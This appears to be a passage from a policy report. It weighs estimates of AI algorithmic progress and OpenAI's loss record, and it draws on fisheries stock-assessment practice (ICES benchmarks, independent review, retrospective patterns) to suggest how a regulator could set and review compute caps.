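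Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations of the past decade from a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Most of the innovations gave less than a 2-fold gain. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results predicted a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, the type of network that preceded the Transformer, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Even after adding innovations they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. Ho's method had given a 22,000-fold gain for the same period.

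They traced most of the gap to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and to a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. The benefit of both changes grows with the size of the training run. Extrapolated to the compute of 2023's leading models, the total gain was a factor of 3,360, and these two changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Over 11 years, a gain of 3,360 works out to a factor of 2.1 a year, and a gain of 100 to 1.5. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and leading models have many thousands of times more.

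A newer experiment gives a similar figure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of public recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had yielded a 12.0-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them is reasonable and gives a gain of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

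Ablations miss any innovation that researchers do not know about or do not test, including any that the leading companies keep secret. They also undervalue some innovations. Patel and Han point out that much research on models went into making very large training runs possible, by keeping them stable or fitting them into memory, and that this benefit barely shows up in small experiments. As Gundlach has stressed in a forum comment, the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues and the earlier study by Ho and colleagues cover only innovations from 2012 to 2023, so they leave out newer optimizers and the reinforcement learning that now follows pretraining.

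### Gains that depend on scale

If an efficiency gain grows with the size of the training run, its yearly factor depends on the size chosen and the older method used for comparison. Suppose the loss above the floor falls with training compute C as C^(−p) under the old method and as C^(−q) under the new one, and q is 1.25 times p. The gain of the new method then grows in proportion to C^0.25. A developer who quadruples compute every year while using the same new method would see efficiency rise by 41% a year measured against the old method, but not at all measured against the previous year's method, because the method hasn't changed.

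This matters because a cap stops the quadrupling. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the difference with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3 times. But if it trains a smaller version of the 2026 model with the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, so the gain is 2.5 times. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold annual gains come from the first kind of calculation.

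Developers held at a fixed amount of compute would get the smaller gain. A regulator who used the larger one would overestimate progress and set the cap too low. The error could shrink over time, though, because researchers working under a cap would have a strong incentive to look for methods that work at small scale, and they could still run experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models and estimated the compute used in the original experiments. About half of the innovations could have been developed with the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. Barnett did not count failed experiments or later full-scale tests, so the true requirements may have been higher.

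### Where the range of 3 to 60 comes from

*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, states that estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3× to 60× per year. It cites Ho and colleagues' 2024 study, Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI, and a 2025 post by Aaron Scher.

The 3 is the 2024 study's central estimate, rounded up from 2.8. Barnett's earlier paper attributes a figure of about 3 to that study alone. The 60 appears in the title of Scher's post, *Catch-Up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. The range therefore runs from a central estimate for pretraining between 2012 and 2023 to a tentative figure for catch-up. It is not a confidence interval, and 3 is not a lower bound, since the 2024 study's interval goes down to 1.8.

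Some estimates cluster near 3, but they could agree by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three: Epoch AI's halving time of 8 months, a guess of about 4 times a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a figure of about 3 that another paper by Gundlach and colleagues derived from the falling price of using open models. Epoch AI's estimate concerns training, while the one based on prices concerns the cost of running a finished model.

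| Estimate | Basis | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss of published models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 (95% interval 1.8–5.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | Ablations and published estimates, 2012–2023 | Under about 1.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 frontier scale | Extrapolation from small models | 2.1 |
| Patel and Han | Benchmark scores at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.9 |
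| Price study | Price of using open models, adjusted for hardware | About 3 |
| Amodei (2025) | Guess | About 4 |
| Scher (2025) | Catch-up | 60 |

More data of the same kind would narrow the interval in the first row but would not close the gap between 1.9 and 60, because they are estimates of different quantities. Averaging the table's rows would be no more justified than averaging the two northern cod indices was.

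### OpenAI's loss record

All the dated estimates in the table stop in 2025 or earlier, and pretraining appears to have changed since. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published loss values for the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wanted to give developers a common measure for safety standards, although publishing the values also gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

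The measure is log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains as the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. OpenAI measured it on a fixed set of its own code that it had held back from training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These scores correspond to a typical (geometric mean) probability for the right token of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

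Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the record of log-perplexity. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times faster. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest internal model.

A forecast for 2026 based on the earlier trend would have been badly wrong. A fall of 0.13 takes ten months at the new rate and would have taken about six years at the old one. A confidence interval around the old line would not have shown this risk, because it is calculated as if the slope stays the same.

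Still, the record does not show that algorithms now improve seven times faster. It plots loss against time, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training FLOP. Without the FLOP figures, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall in loss came from better methods and how much from larger training runs. The scaling law also gives reason to doubt the size of the jump. If E and γ have not changed, a slope seven times steeper means that the yearly growth factor of effective compute has been raised to at least the seventh power, so a factor of 2 would become more than 100. It seems more plausible that growth before 2026 was unusually slow.

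There is some evidence for that. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), an anonymous forum writer argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep line partly reflects that backlog and should flatten. A single line from late 2022 to late 2026 would fall by about 0.05 a year, still more than twice the old rate.

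Measurement may also have exaggerated the contrast. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss could have looked flat while the models were improving. The test set is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, although Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, doubts it.

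A regulator would have had to set a cap before this argument ended. If the break is real and lasting, a cap based on data to 2025 is far too loose, and if it is a backlog, a cap based on 2026 alone will soon be too strict. The older estimates are still useful as history, but a regulator can't use any of them as the current rate without checking it again.

### Other tasks and later training

After pretraining, developers improve a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good grade. Pretraining loss does not measure this improvement. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were about the same. GPT-4o scored 127 on a general capability index and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. When Anthropic published its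 own loss curve in December 2026, Kaplan (2026) also warned, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that loss is good for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning.

Ivanov estimated the size of this omission in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier of those models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Tracking only loss would therefore miss about half of the progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure holds for leading companies' closed models, especially if a limit on loss pushed developers to put more effort into later training.

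The measures can even conflict on whether progress has sped up. METR's researchers noticed that OpenAI's loss broke its trend in 2026 while two capability indexes did not (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). They tentatively explain this by differences in how well models use a long series of output tokens. A model that predicts single tokens better does not necessarily reason better over thousands of them.

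Results also vary from task to task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked at four measures of capability and found no acceleration in one of them, based on a test called WeirdML that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on work of that kind. For pretraining, there is a striking example in Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), in which a small AI company compared its own training recipe with those of leading open models:

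| Test text | Compute saving over DeepSeek V4 Pro | Compute saving over Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48× | 47× |
| Research papers | 45× | 35× |
| Mathematical reasoning | 127× | 15× |

The two rivals look equally efficient on code, but one looks eight times as efficient as the other on mathematics. Magic's result creates another problem for a regulator, because a cap based on average efficiency would be much too loose for a company dozens of times more efficient than its competitors at the same date.

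A model's performance also depends on how much computation it uses while answering. A model may solve a problem in an hour that it could not solve in a minute, with no change in its training FLOP. A benchmark score combines this effect with the effect of training unless the tester fixes the computation allowed for each answer.

### Building an official index

An official index of algorithmic progress would need secret test texts that stay the same from year to year, a loss measured per byte of text so that changes in tokenization do not affect it, and the training FLOP of every model. Developers would also have to train small versions of new models on old budgets, as in Davidson's second calculation, and testers would have to score finished models with a fixed allowance of computation per answer. Most of this requires access that developers now grant on their own terms. For METR's *Independent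 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed the evaluators confidential evidence but redacted most of what they had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A regulator could let developers keep such data from the public, but it would need a legal right to see the data itself. Each published figure should come with separate ranges for pretraining, later training and different scales.

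## Having the assessment model reviewed independently

The analysts who build an assessment decide which surveys to trust, how to weight them and which values to fix in advance. These choices can change the estimate more than a new year of data does, so fisheries bodies put them through a benchmark review every few years. Between reviews, the analysts add each year's data to the accepted model without changing its structure. This stops them from adjusting the model until it gives a welcome answer, but they may have to keep using it after noticing its faults.

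### How a benchmark works

ICES has three levels of review. The expert group that runs an assessment can make small technical changes itself. One or two larger changes, such as a corrected data series or a new assumption about natural mortality, go to reviewers from outside the group, a process that generally takes a year. A full benchmark re-examines the data, the method and its assumptions. The Advisory Committee decides which stocks get a benchmark, considering the perceived risks, the time since the last one and how well prepared the work is.

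A benchmark starts from terms of reference, which list the questions it has to answer. For South Pacific jack mackerel, the priorities in SPRFMO's *SCW16 Jack Mackerel Benchmark Workshop 2026* include acoustic sampling, the ages of the fish and better ways to adjust commercial catch rates. At a data workshop, scientists then decide which data are good enough to use. ICES's *Benchmark Invitation* (2022) encourages stakeholders to offer their own data series.

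An assessment workshop usually follows a few months later, where the group compares versions of the model and recalculates the reference points. One chair comes from ICES and the other from the external reviewers, whom ICES recruits from outside its own network. The reviewers comment on the work in the final report, and the Advisory Committee approves or rejects the outcome. For blue whiting, ICES's *Benchmarks* lists the data workshop for 7–11 December 2026 and the assessment workshop for 22–26 February 2027.

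The United States has several regional review systems. Two of them, SEDAR (Southeast Data, Assessment, and Review) and the STAR (Stock Assessment Review) panels on the West Coast, draw some of their reviewers from the Center for Independent Experts (CIE). NOAA Fisheries pays for the CIE, but a contractor picks the reviewers and screens them for conflicts of interest.

| Process | Who picks the reviewers | Result |
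|---|---|---|
| ICES benchmark | ICES | A report with the reviewers' comments, which the Advisory Committee approves or rejects |
| SEDAR | Regional councils and the CIE | A panel report on whether the assessment is fit for management |
| STAR panel | The Pacific council's scientific committee, NOAA Fisheries and the CIE | A panel report, after which the scientific committee decides whether to endorse the assessment |
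| CIE review | The contractor | A separate report from each reviewer |

ICES asks all its experts to declare conflicts of interest, but it still chooses who reviews its own work. Under the CIE system, the agency does not choose its reviewers.

In both systems the pool of qualified people is small. Jim Ianelli leads the assessment of pollock in the eastern Bering Sea. The CIE reviewed that model in May 2025, and in the same month he reviewed Chile's toothfish model. Anders Nielsen, one of the pollock reviewers, also co-wrote the 2025 mackerel benchmark. Such reviewers have no stake in the fishery, but they share methods with the people they review and may miss the same errors.

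### When reviewers find faults

Reviewers can reject a model outright, as a panel did in 2016 for witch flounder off New England. Scientists then had to derive the catch advice from survey catches. Because rejection leaves managers with an older or cruder method, reviewers often accept a model they know is flawed and ask for caution in using it.

In *Independent External Review of Patagonian toothfish, Dissostichus eleginoides*, Licandeo and Ianelli judged Chile's assessment model a reasonable basis for management but thought it probably overestimated the stock. No survey independent of the fishery exists, so the model relies on commercial catch rates, which it fits poorly. For the small-boat fleet, 85.9% of the catch-rate data come from 1986–2003. The recorded ages also include far more very old fish than a heavily fished stock should have.

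The reviewers advised managers to use a biomass figure from the 15th to 20th percentile of the estimates and to keep fishing mortality at no more than three quarters of FMSY. They also asked for a tagging programme to show how the fish move between areas. A 2015 review had already pointed out that gap in knowledge.

The pollock review shows how slowly recommendations can take effect, even in a well-funded fishery. All three reviewers were concerned that the model left out Russian catches, although scientists generally regard pollock on both sides of the border as one stock. In some years the Russian catch equals 20% to 45% of the American one. *Eastern Bering Sea walleye pollock stock assessment research (part 2)* (Ianelli, McGilliard and Wassermann, 2025) describes the team's progress four months after the review. The team had moved the model to newer software, as the reviewers wanted, and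 the new version gave practically the same estimates as the old. It was still working on the Russian catches and had deferred new methods for modelling growth and weighting data. The team had therefore started with the change that could not affect the catch limit, though the new software makes some of the later changes easier.

### The 2025 mackerel benchmark

The Northeast Atlantic mackerel model had known problems before its 2025 benchmark. The Pelagic Advisory Council, in which fishing and environmental groups jointly advise the European Commission, lists the main ones in its *Pelagic Advisory Council Advice on the Benchmark report on Northeast Atlantic Mackerel* (2025). The model fitted the egg survey badly, and its estimates of the youngest fish poorly predicted how many would survive to be caught. New data had also changed its estimates of past stock size by as much as 2 million tonnes.

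The group changed the model to start the series in 1998, exclude fish younger than two, and convert the tagging data into an index of abundance at each age instead of using the raw numbers of recaptured fish. The change to natural mortality had the largest effect. Haanæs, in *Natural mortality higher than expected for mackerel*, explains that the old model assumed that 14% of mackerel of every age died of natural causes each year. The new rate is higher, especially for young fish, which more predators can eat.

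A higher natural mortality (M) makes the estimated past stock larger. If 100 fish from one brood are alive at age eight, then, ignoring the catch, 212 were alive at age three if M is 0.15, and 349 if M is 0.25. The new model therefore estimated more young mackerel to account for the same catches and survey results. *Benchmark workshop on mackerel and Norwegian spring-spawning herring (WKBMACNSSH)* (Bartolino, Bjarnason and colleagues, 2025) reports that estimated SSB rose by 60% and estimated fishing mortality fell by 26%.

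The reference points changed as well:

| Reference point | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blim | 2.00 million t | 3.07 million t | +53% |
| MSY Btrigger | 2.58 million t | 4.12 million t | +60% |
| FMSY | 0.26 | 0.191 | −27% |

Blim rose because ICES sets it at the lowest SSB that produced good recruitment, based on 2002, 2004 and 2005. When the model's SSB estimates for those years increase, so does Blim.

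The revision raised the estimates for recent years less than those for earlier years, which made the stock's current state look worse. ICES's *Mackerel in subareas 1–8 and 14, and in Division 9.a* (2024) forecast an SSB of 2.77 million tonnes for 2024, just above the old MSY Btrigger. A year later, the forecast for 2025 was almost the same, at 2.74 million tonnes, but was below the revised Blim. Part of that change in status was due to a real decline, which both versions of the model show.

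Some people drew the opposite conclusion. Quentin (2026), in *Re-evaluation indicates mackerel has not been overfished*, quotes Sigurjón Thórðarson, a biologist and member of Iceland's parliament, who argued that fleets had underfished the stock at its peak by as much as 1.4 million tonnes. His argument leaves out the change in FMSY. Estimated fishing mortality and FMSY both fell by about a quarter, so a fleet that had fished 40% above the old FMSY would still be about 40% above the new one.

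Critics of the repeated revisions have a better case. Quentin (2025) reports in *Sparks fly over ICES mackerel advice* that Fiskebåt, which represents Norwegian vessel operators, complained of years of retrospective adjustments and of "a science in the dark". Natural mortality is very hard to measure, and the benchmark group itself wants to revisit the new values and find out why the model follows the catch data too closely. The next benchmark could therefore change the estimates of the stock's history again.

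### Which years of recruitment to assume

ICES usually bases the recruitment in its forecasts on a run of past years. For the 2025 advice, it used the average for 1990–2022. Recruitment had since been lower, and the choice of a more recent period caused a dispute. PelAC's *Pelagic Advisory Council MIRIA preparatory meeting statement* describes the dispute step by step.

In early March 2025 the Advisory Committee approved new guidelines, under which a forecast for a stock below Blim should use the most plausible low-productivity scenario. Later that month the mackerel benchmark chose recruitment from 2014 onwards, because productivity had dropped around then. Two external reviewers examined the report, and the Advisory Committee approved it.

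In August and September the expert group tried starting in 2017 instead of 2014. Recruitment was higher from 2014 to 2016 than in later years, so leaving out those three years made the forecast more pessimistic. The group found no scientific justification for departing from the benchmark and kept 2014. The drafting group then switched to 2017 after talking to the expert group's chair, and the Advisory Committee approved the switch. According to the published advice, the later period reflects the low productivity now observed.

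According to PelAC, the switch reduced the advised catch from 299,010 to 174,357 tonnes. ICES's forecast shows how three years of data could have this effect. With recruitment data from 2017 onwards, a catch of 299,010 tonnes would leave an SSB of 2.96 million tonnes in 2027, about 3% below Blim, and that shortfall triggered the rule's extra cut. ICES had assumed the numbers of some young fish, and these fish made up so much of the forecast SSB that 9% more of them would have prevented the shortfall.

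Ian Gatt, who heads the Scottish Pelagic Fishermen's Association, called the choice of period arbitrary. PelAC accepted the final figure and objected only to the process. It thinks the expert group should decide scientific questions, and that ICES should have published the new guidelines before the drafting group met.

Both starting years are defensible. A visible drop in productivity in 2014 supports the benchmark's choice, and eight or nine more recent years that were worse still support the drafting group's. But the external reviewers had examined the benchmark's choice, and the drafting group replaced it within weeks of publication. The review had settled the model but left the starting year open to change, and changing it moved the limit by more than 120,000 tonnes.

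The first evidence since then favours the higher recruitment. *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), from Norway's Institute of Marine Research (Havforskningsinstituttet), gives an SSB of 3.2 million tonnes for 2026, with an expected catch of about 400,000 tonnes. ICES had forecast an SSB of about 2.7 million tonnes for a catch of that size. The institute credits a sharp cut in fishing and a decent number of two-year-olds. One year of data is not enough to show which period is the better guide, and the institute still estimates a 33% risk that the stock will be below Blim in 2028 if governments follow the new advice.

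### Benefits and delays

It is hard to show that review makes assessments more accurate, because nobody knows the true size of the stock. The evidence from mackerel is indirect. ICES found that the new model's past estimates change less as data are added, and that one more year of data narrowed the uncertainty without changing the estimated state of the stock. But analysts prefer models that behave this way, and a model with stable estimates can still be inaccurate.

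The previous mackerel benchmark was in 2019, so the faulty model stayed in use for six years. The new report came out in June 2025, but ICES did not recalculate its advice for that year, and the new model first affected a catch limit in 2026.

ICES had estimated that western horse mackerel was below Blim and advised a catch of zero, but after a benchmark in 2024 it estimated that the stock was at around MSY Btrigger, as PelAC (2025) notes. If the new model is right, there was no good reason to close the fishery. The review still left room for judgement, as *Benchmark workshop on horse mackerel and boarfish (WKBHMB)* found two models acceptable and kept the one that the assessor knew better.

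PelAC (2024) calls for a way to trigger extra reviews when the advice doesn't match what stakeholders see at sea. These reviews could catch errors sooner, but fishing companies would have more reason to trigger them when the advised catch is low than when it is high. PelAC also calls for several assessors for each stock, preferably from different institutes, which would expose weak assumptions without waiting for a benchmark.

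### Who could review an effective-compute model

A regulator could copy the CIE by paying for the review and letting a contractor pick the reviewers. The reviewers would need to see developers' training records and rerun the model on them in confidence, then publish their conclusions without the confidential figures. Finding suitable reviewers would be harder than in fisheries. A pollock scientist can review Chilean toothfish with nothing to gain, but the same cap would bind every leading AI developer, and most people who have worked on the largest training runs work for one of them. METR, Epoch AI, universities and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute could supply reviewers, although some of these also have ties to developers. METR depends on them for access, and OpenAI funded Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. The regulator could exclude anyone with recent pay or shares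 from a developer and have each reviewer report separately, as the CIE does. The terms of reference should cover the assumed rate of algorithmic progress for the coming year, because that assumption could move a cap as much as the recruitment years moved the mackerel advice. A full review that takes more than a year would be too slow for a field in which OpenAI's loss trend changed within months, so the regulator would also need the power to call a short review whenever new data depart from the forecast.

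## Checking estimates against later revisions

Reviewers cannot compare a model's past estimates with the true stock, so they judge the model partly by how its estimate for a given year changes as later data come in. Revisions that raise the estimate about as often as they lower it look like ordinary noise. A run of revisions in one direction is called a retrospective pattern. If the revisions are consistently downward, managers have been setting catch limits from estimates that were too high, judged by the later ones.

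The estimate for the final year of an assessment is the most open to revision because it has the least data behind it. It also matters most for setting the next catch limit.

### The retrospective test

An analyst first fits the model to all the data, for example through 2025, then deletes the 2025 data, refits the model and notes its estimate of SSB for 2024, which is now the final year. Deleting 2024 as well gives a final-year estimate for 2023, and so on, usually for five to seven rounds, called peels. Each peel roughly reproduces the estimate managers would have had at the time, and the full model gives the estimate for the same year with hindsight.

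Huynh, Legault and colleagues (2022), in *A closed-loop simulation framework and indicator approach*, give the formula for the usual summary statistic, Mohn's rho (ρ), which is the average relative difference over n peels:

ρ = (1/n) × Σ (final-year estimate in the peel ÷ full model's estimate for that year − 1)

Here are five invented peels:

| Years of data dropped | Final year | Estimate without later data (t) | Full model's estimate (t) | Relative difference |
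|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2024 | 460,000 | 400,000 | +0.15 |
| 2 | 2023 | 504,000 | 420,000 | +0.20 |
| 3 | 2022 | 585,000 | 450,000 | +0.30 |
| 4 | 2021 | 600,000 | 480,000 | +0.25 |
| 5 | 2020 | 675,000 | 500,000 | +0.35 |

The differences add up to 1.25, so ρ is 0.25. On average, the final-year estimates were 25% higher than the full model's values. Managers aiming to take 20% of the stock in 2020 would have allowed a catch of 135,000 tonnes, which is 27% of the stock as the full model now estimates it.

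A positive ρ means that later data lower the estimates, and a negative ρ means that they raise them. The statistic detects revisions that consistently go in one direction, rather than inaccuracy in general. Differences with opposite signs cancel out, so a model with very unstable estimates can still have a ρ near zero.

A strong pattern of downward revisions can produce puzzling advice. Huynh and colleagues describe successive assessments that each show the stock growing but also lower the previous assessment's estimates of its size for every year. The growth and the downward revision roughly cancel, so the advised catch stays flat for years.

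### Why the test doesn't identify the cause

A retrospective pattern usually arises because something changed over time and the model treated it as constant. The main suspected causes are changes in unreported catch, natural mortality and the share of the fish that a survey catches.

Suppose a survey finds many young fish, and the model estimates the new brood at 100 million, based on how past surveys related to the stock. As the brood grows up and the fleet catches it, the recorded catches plus the assumed natural deaths provide a second estimate of its original size. If this second estimate is only 70 million, the model lowers its estimate of the brood.

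Three causes could produce much the same pattern. Crews may have failed to report part of their catch, or more fish may have died of natural causes than the model assumes. In either case there really were 100 million young fish, so the revision to 70 million made the estimate less accurate, although fewer of those fish are still alive than the first estimate implied. The survey may instead have begun catching a larger share of the fish, perhaps because of a new net. In that case there were only ever 70 million, and the revision was correct.

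Huynh and colleagues built three versions of the history of Gulf of Maine cod, each of which explained the pattern differently and removed most of it. In the first, the fleet had reported only 44% of its catch since 2009. In the second, natural mortality had risen from 0.2 to 0.45. In the third, natural mortality had risen to 0.4 and the fleet had reported 80% of its catch. The maximum sustainable yield was 14 times as large in the first version as in the second, so a manager who picked the wrong one could seriously misjudge how much fishing the stock can support.

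Sometimes no single explanation for the revisions is believable. *Data-rich but model-resistant* (Legault, Wiedenmann and colleagues, 2023) reports that removing the strong revision patterns for stocks off the northeastern United States required very large changes to the models. Either the true catch had to be three to five times the reported catch, or natural mortality had to rise from 0.2 to nearly 1.0, which would cut the share of fish surviving a year without fishing from 82% to 37%. Review panels did not find changes this large credible.

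In simulations, where the analyst knows the true stock, ρ has shown no reliable relationship to either the size or the direction of the error in the final year's biomass. A ρ of 0.25 is therefore not proof that the current estimate is 25% too high.

### Revisions across 230 stocks

Peels leave out revisions that come from adopting a new model or correcting old data. Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024) included these revisions in *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* by comparing assessments that had actually been used. They gathered 986 assessments of 230 stocks, including most of the world's largest fisheries. For each older assessment, they divided the SSB in its final year by the highest SSB in the series, which gives a relative biomass between 0 and 1. They then compared this with the relative biomass for the same year in the newest assessment of that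 stock.

The older assessments overestimated relative biomass by an average of 11.5%, with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. They overestimated it for 152 stocks (66%) and underestimated it for 77 (33%). Almost all of the bias came from the estimates of current biomass, and very little from those of the historical maximum.

The average bias was 11.5%, but many individual errors were far larger. About 17% of the old estimates were more than 1.5 times the newest value, and 8.5% were more than double. Estimates of biomass for the same year differed between assessments by an average factor of 1.40. For Pacific cod in the Gulf of Alaska, the factor was 1.49 between consecutive assessments, much more than expected from the models' stated uncertainty intervals. Correcting every estimate for the average bias would therefore remove only a small part of the error for a typical stock.

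The pattern was worst for the 93 stocks that Edgar and colleagues classed as overfished (relative biomass below 0.4). Older assessments of these stocks often showed an upturn in the last two years that later assessments erased, which Edgar and colleagues call a phantom recovery. For example, a stock might stay at 100,000 tonnes for a decade while each assessment puts the last two years at 110,000 and 125,000. Two years later, a new assessment would correct those figures to 100,000 but show a new upturn in the most recent years. Managers would see a recovery each time, so they would overestimate the stock and also think that their current limits were working.

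In a statistical model by Edgar and colleagues, estimates for collapsed stocks, those below a tenth of their maximum, fell by half after 14 years of further assessments, while estimates for stocks in good condition rose by 23%. The bias in the earlier estimates was larger where the sea was warming quickly and smaller where the data series was long. Edgar and colleagues found no sign that recent assessments were less biased than older ones.

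They also estimated how many stocks have collapsed without anyone noticing. If today's assessments contain the same biases as past ones, 24 of the 230 stocks have collapsed, not the 13 shown in the assessments. This is the source of the paper's widely quoted claim that 85% more stocks have collapsed than people recognize. The additional 11 stocks are an extrapolation, so the claim is much less certain than the 11.5% figure.

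The way stocks were sorted may also partly explain the contrast between overfished and healthy stocks. Edgar and colleagues classified stocks by their newest estimates. If those estimates contain random errors, some stocks will count as overfished only because the newest figure is too low, and their older figures will then look too high. The reverse will happen among healthy stocks. The results changed little when Edgar and colleagues instead classified stocks by their condition five years before the final year. That makes the problem less likely but does not rule it out, because an assessment that underestimates one year often underestimates nearby years too. The 11.5% average does not have this problem because it covers all the stocks together.

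### The newest assessment is not the truth

*Science* published a supportive commentary, *Taking stock of global fisheries* (Froese and Pauly, 2024), in the same issue. Froese and Pauly blame the bias mainly on standard models that overestimate how productive a depleted stock is. Such a model would keep forecasting a recovery that does not come. They also ask why agencies that knew of a strong bias had not corrected for it, or at least widened their stated uncertainty.

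Other fisheries scientists objected. *Counting all the fish in the sea may be even trickier* (2024), a New York Times article reprinted in West Hawaii Today, quotes Steven Cadrin, who has worked on stock assessments for decades. Cadrin called the findings "invalid", partly because the study measured accuracy against the newest assessments, which may be just as prone to error. By the study's reasoning, the estimates in today's newest assessments will also count as biased in a few years, when newer assessments are available.

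Ray Hilborn, a fisheries scientist at the University of Washington, made a similar objection at a meeting of the scientific committee that advises the US Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council (*153rd Meeting of the Scientific and Statistical Committee*, 2024). He also thought that the study should have used geometric means instead of medians, but that criticism seems mistaken, since the 11.5% is a geometric mean. He added that stocks become overfished mainly because environmental shifts reduce the survival of young fish, or because fleets catch more than scientists advise. On this view, the rule that turns an estimate into a catch limit matters more than the accuracy of any one assessment.

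Edgar and colleagues anticipated the main objection, arguing that the newest assessment should be the most accurate on average because it has the longest data series and draws on the most knowledge. Their argument is reasonable for errors that more data can fix. An analyst in 2025 knows how many of the fish born in 2015 were later caught, which no one could have known in 2016. But a longer series does not fix an error that the old and new assessments share, such as a wrong value for natural mortality. The 2025 mackerel revision, for example, raised estimates of the past stock largely by changing the assumed natural mortality.

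The study is good evidence that scientists later lowered the estimates behind most catch limits, but it does not show how far those estimates were from the true stock. The real bias could be smaller than 11.5%, or larger if the newest assessments are also too high. The revisions are still a problem for managers, who have to set each year's limit from the estimate available at the time.

### Adjusting the estimate

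The quickest remedy is to assume that the pattern will continue and correct for it in advance:

adjusted SSB = estimated SSB ÷ (1 + ρ)

In the invented example, the full model estimates the 2025 stock at 390,000 tonnes. With ρ at 0.25, the adjusted estimate is 312,000 tonnes, so a limit of 20% of the stock falls from 78,000 tonnes to 62,400.

Agencies need a rule for when to do this, because even a sound model produces a small ρ by chance. A common rule of thumb for medium- and long-lived species is that values between −0.15 and 0.2 are acceptable. *Enhancing data-limited assessments with random effects* (2023), a study of Korean chub mackerel, cites wider limits of −0.22 and 0.3 and notes that a definitive threshold is hard to establish.

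Scientists in the northeastern United States instead judge the pattern against the model's own uncertainty. According to Legault and colleagues, they call it strong if the adjusted value lies outside the 90% confidence interval of the original estimate, and then use the adjusted value to assess the stock's status and forecast catches. If the interval in the example ran from 330,000 to 460,000 tonnes, they would use 312,000. If it ran from 300,000 to 500,000, they would keep 390,000. Oddly, a less precise model with the same ρ can therefore go uncorrected and lead to a higher catch limit.

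Huynh and colleagues tested the adjustment by simulating each of their three versions of Gulf of Maine cod 100 times over 50 years. A new assessment set the catch every three years. The simulated managers used one of two existing assessment models, with or without the adjustment, or averaged the catch advice from both.

In the two versions with higher natural mortality, the stock generally crashed if managers made no adjustment. Dividing by (1 + ρ) prevented the crashes, but overfishing still happened more often than not. The adjustment probably helped because in all three versions the recent stock was smaller than the assessments showed, and because a smaller catch is safer for a depleted stock whatever caused the pattern.

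For New England pollock, a much healthier stock, every method kept the biomass high. The adjustment mainly reduced the fleet's catch in the first ten years. Whether the adjustment is worth the lost catch therefore depends on the condition of the stock, which is itself uncertain.

### Changing or rejecting the model

Dividing by (1 + ρ) changes the number that managers use but does not correct the model, so the pattern can return in the next assessment. Adjustment did not permanently fix the problem for Georges Bank yellowtail flounder, a flatfish that the United States and Canada share. Legault and colleagues list it among four stocks in the region whose age-based models reviewers rejected, largely because of high positive values of ρ. The others were Atlantic mackerel, Georges Bank cod and witch flounder. Reviewers in the region have no fixed value of ρ at which they must reject a model,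 but they are more likely to reject one when the pattern persists through several assessments.

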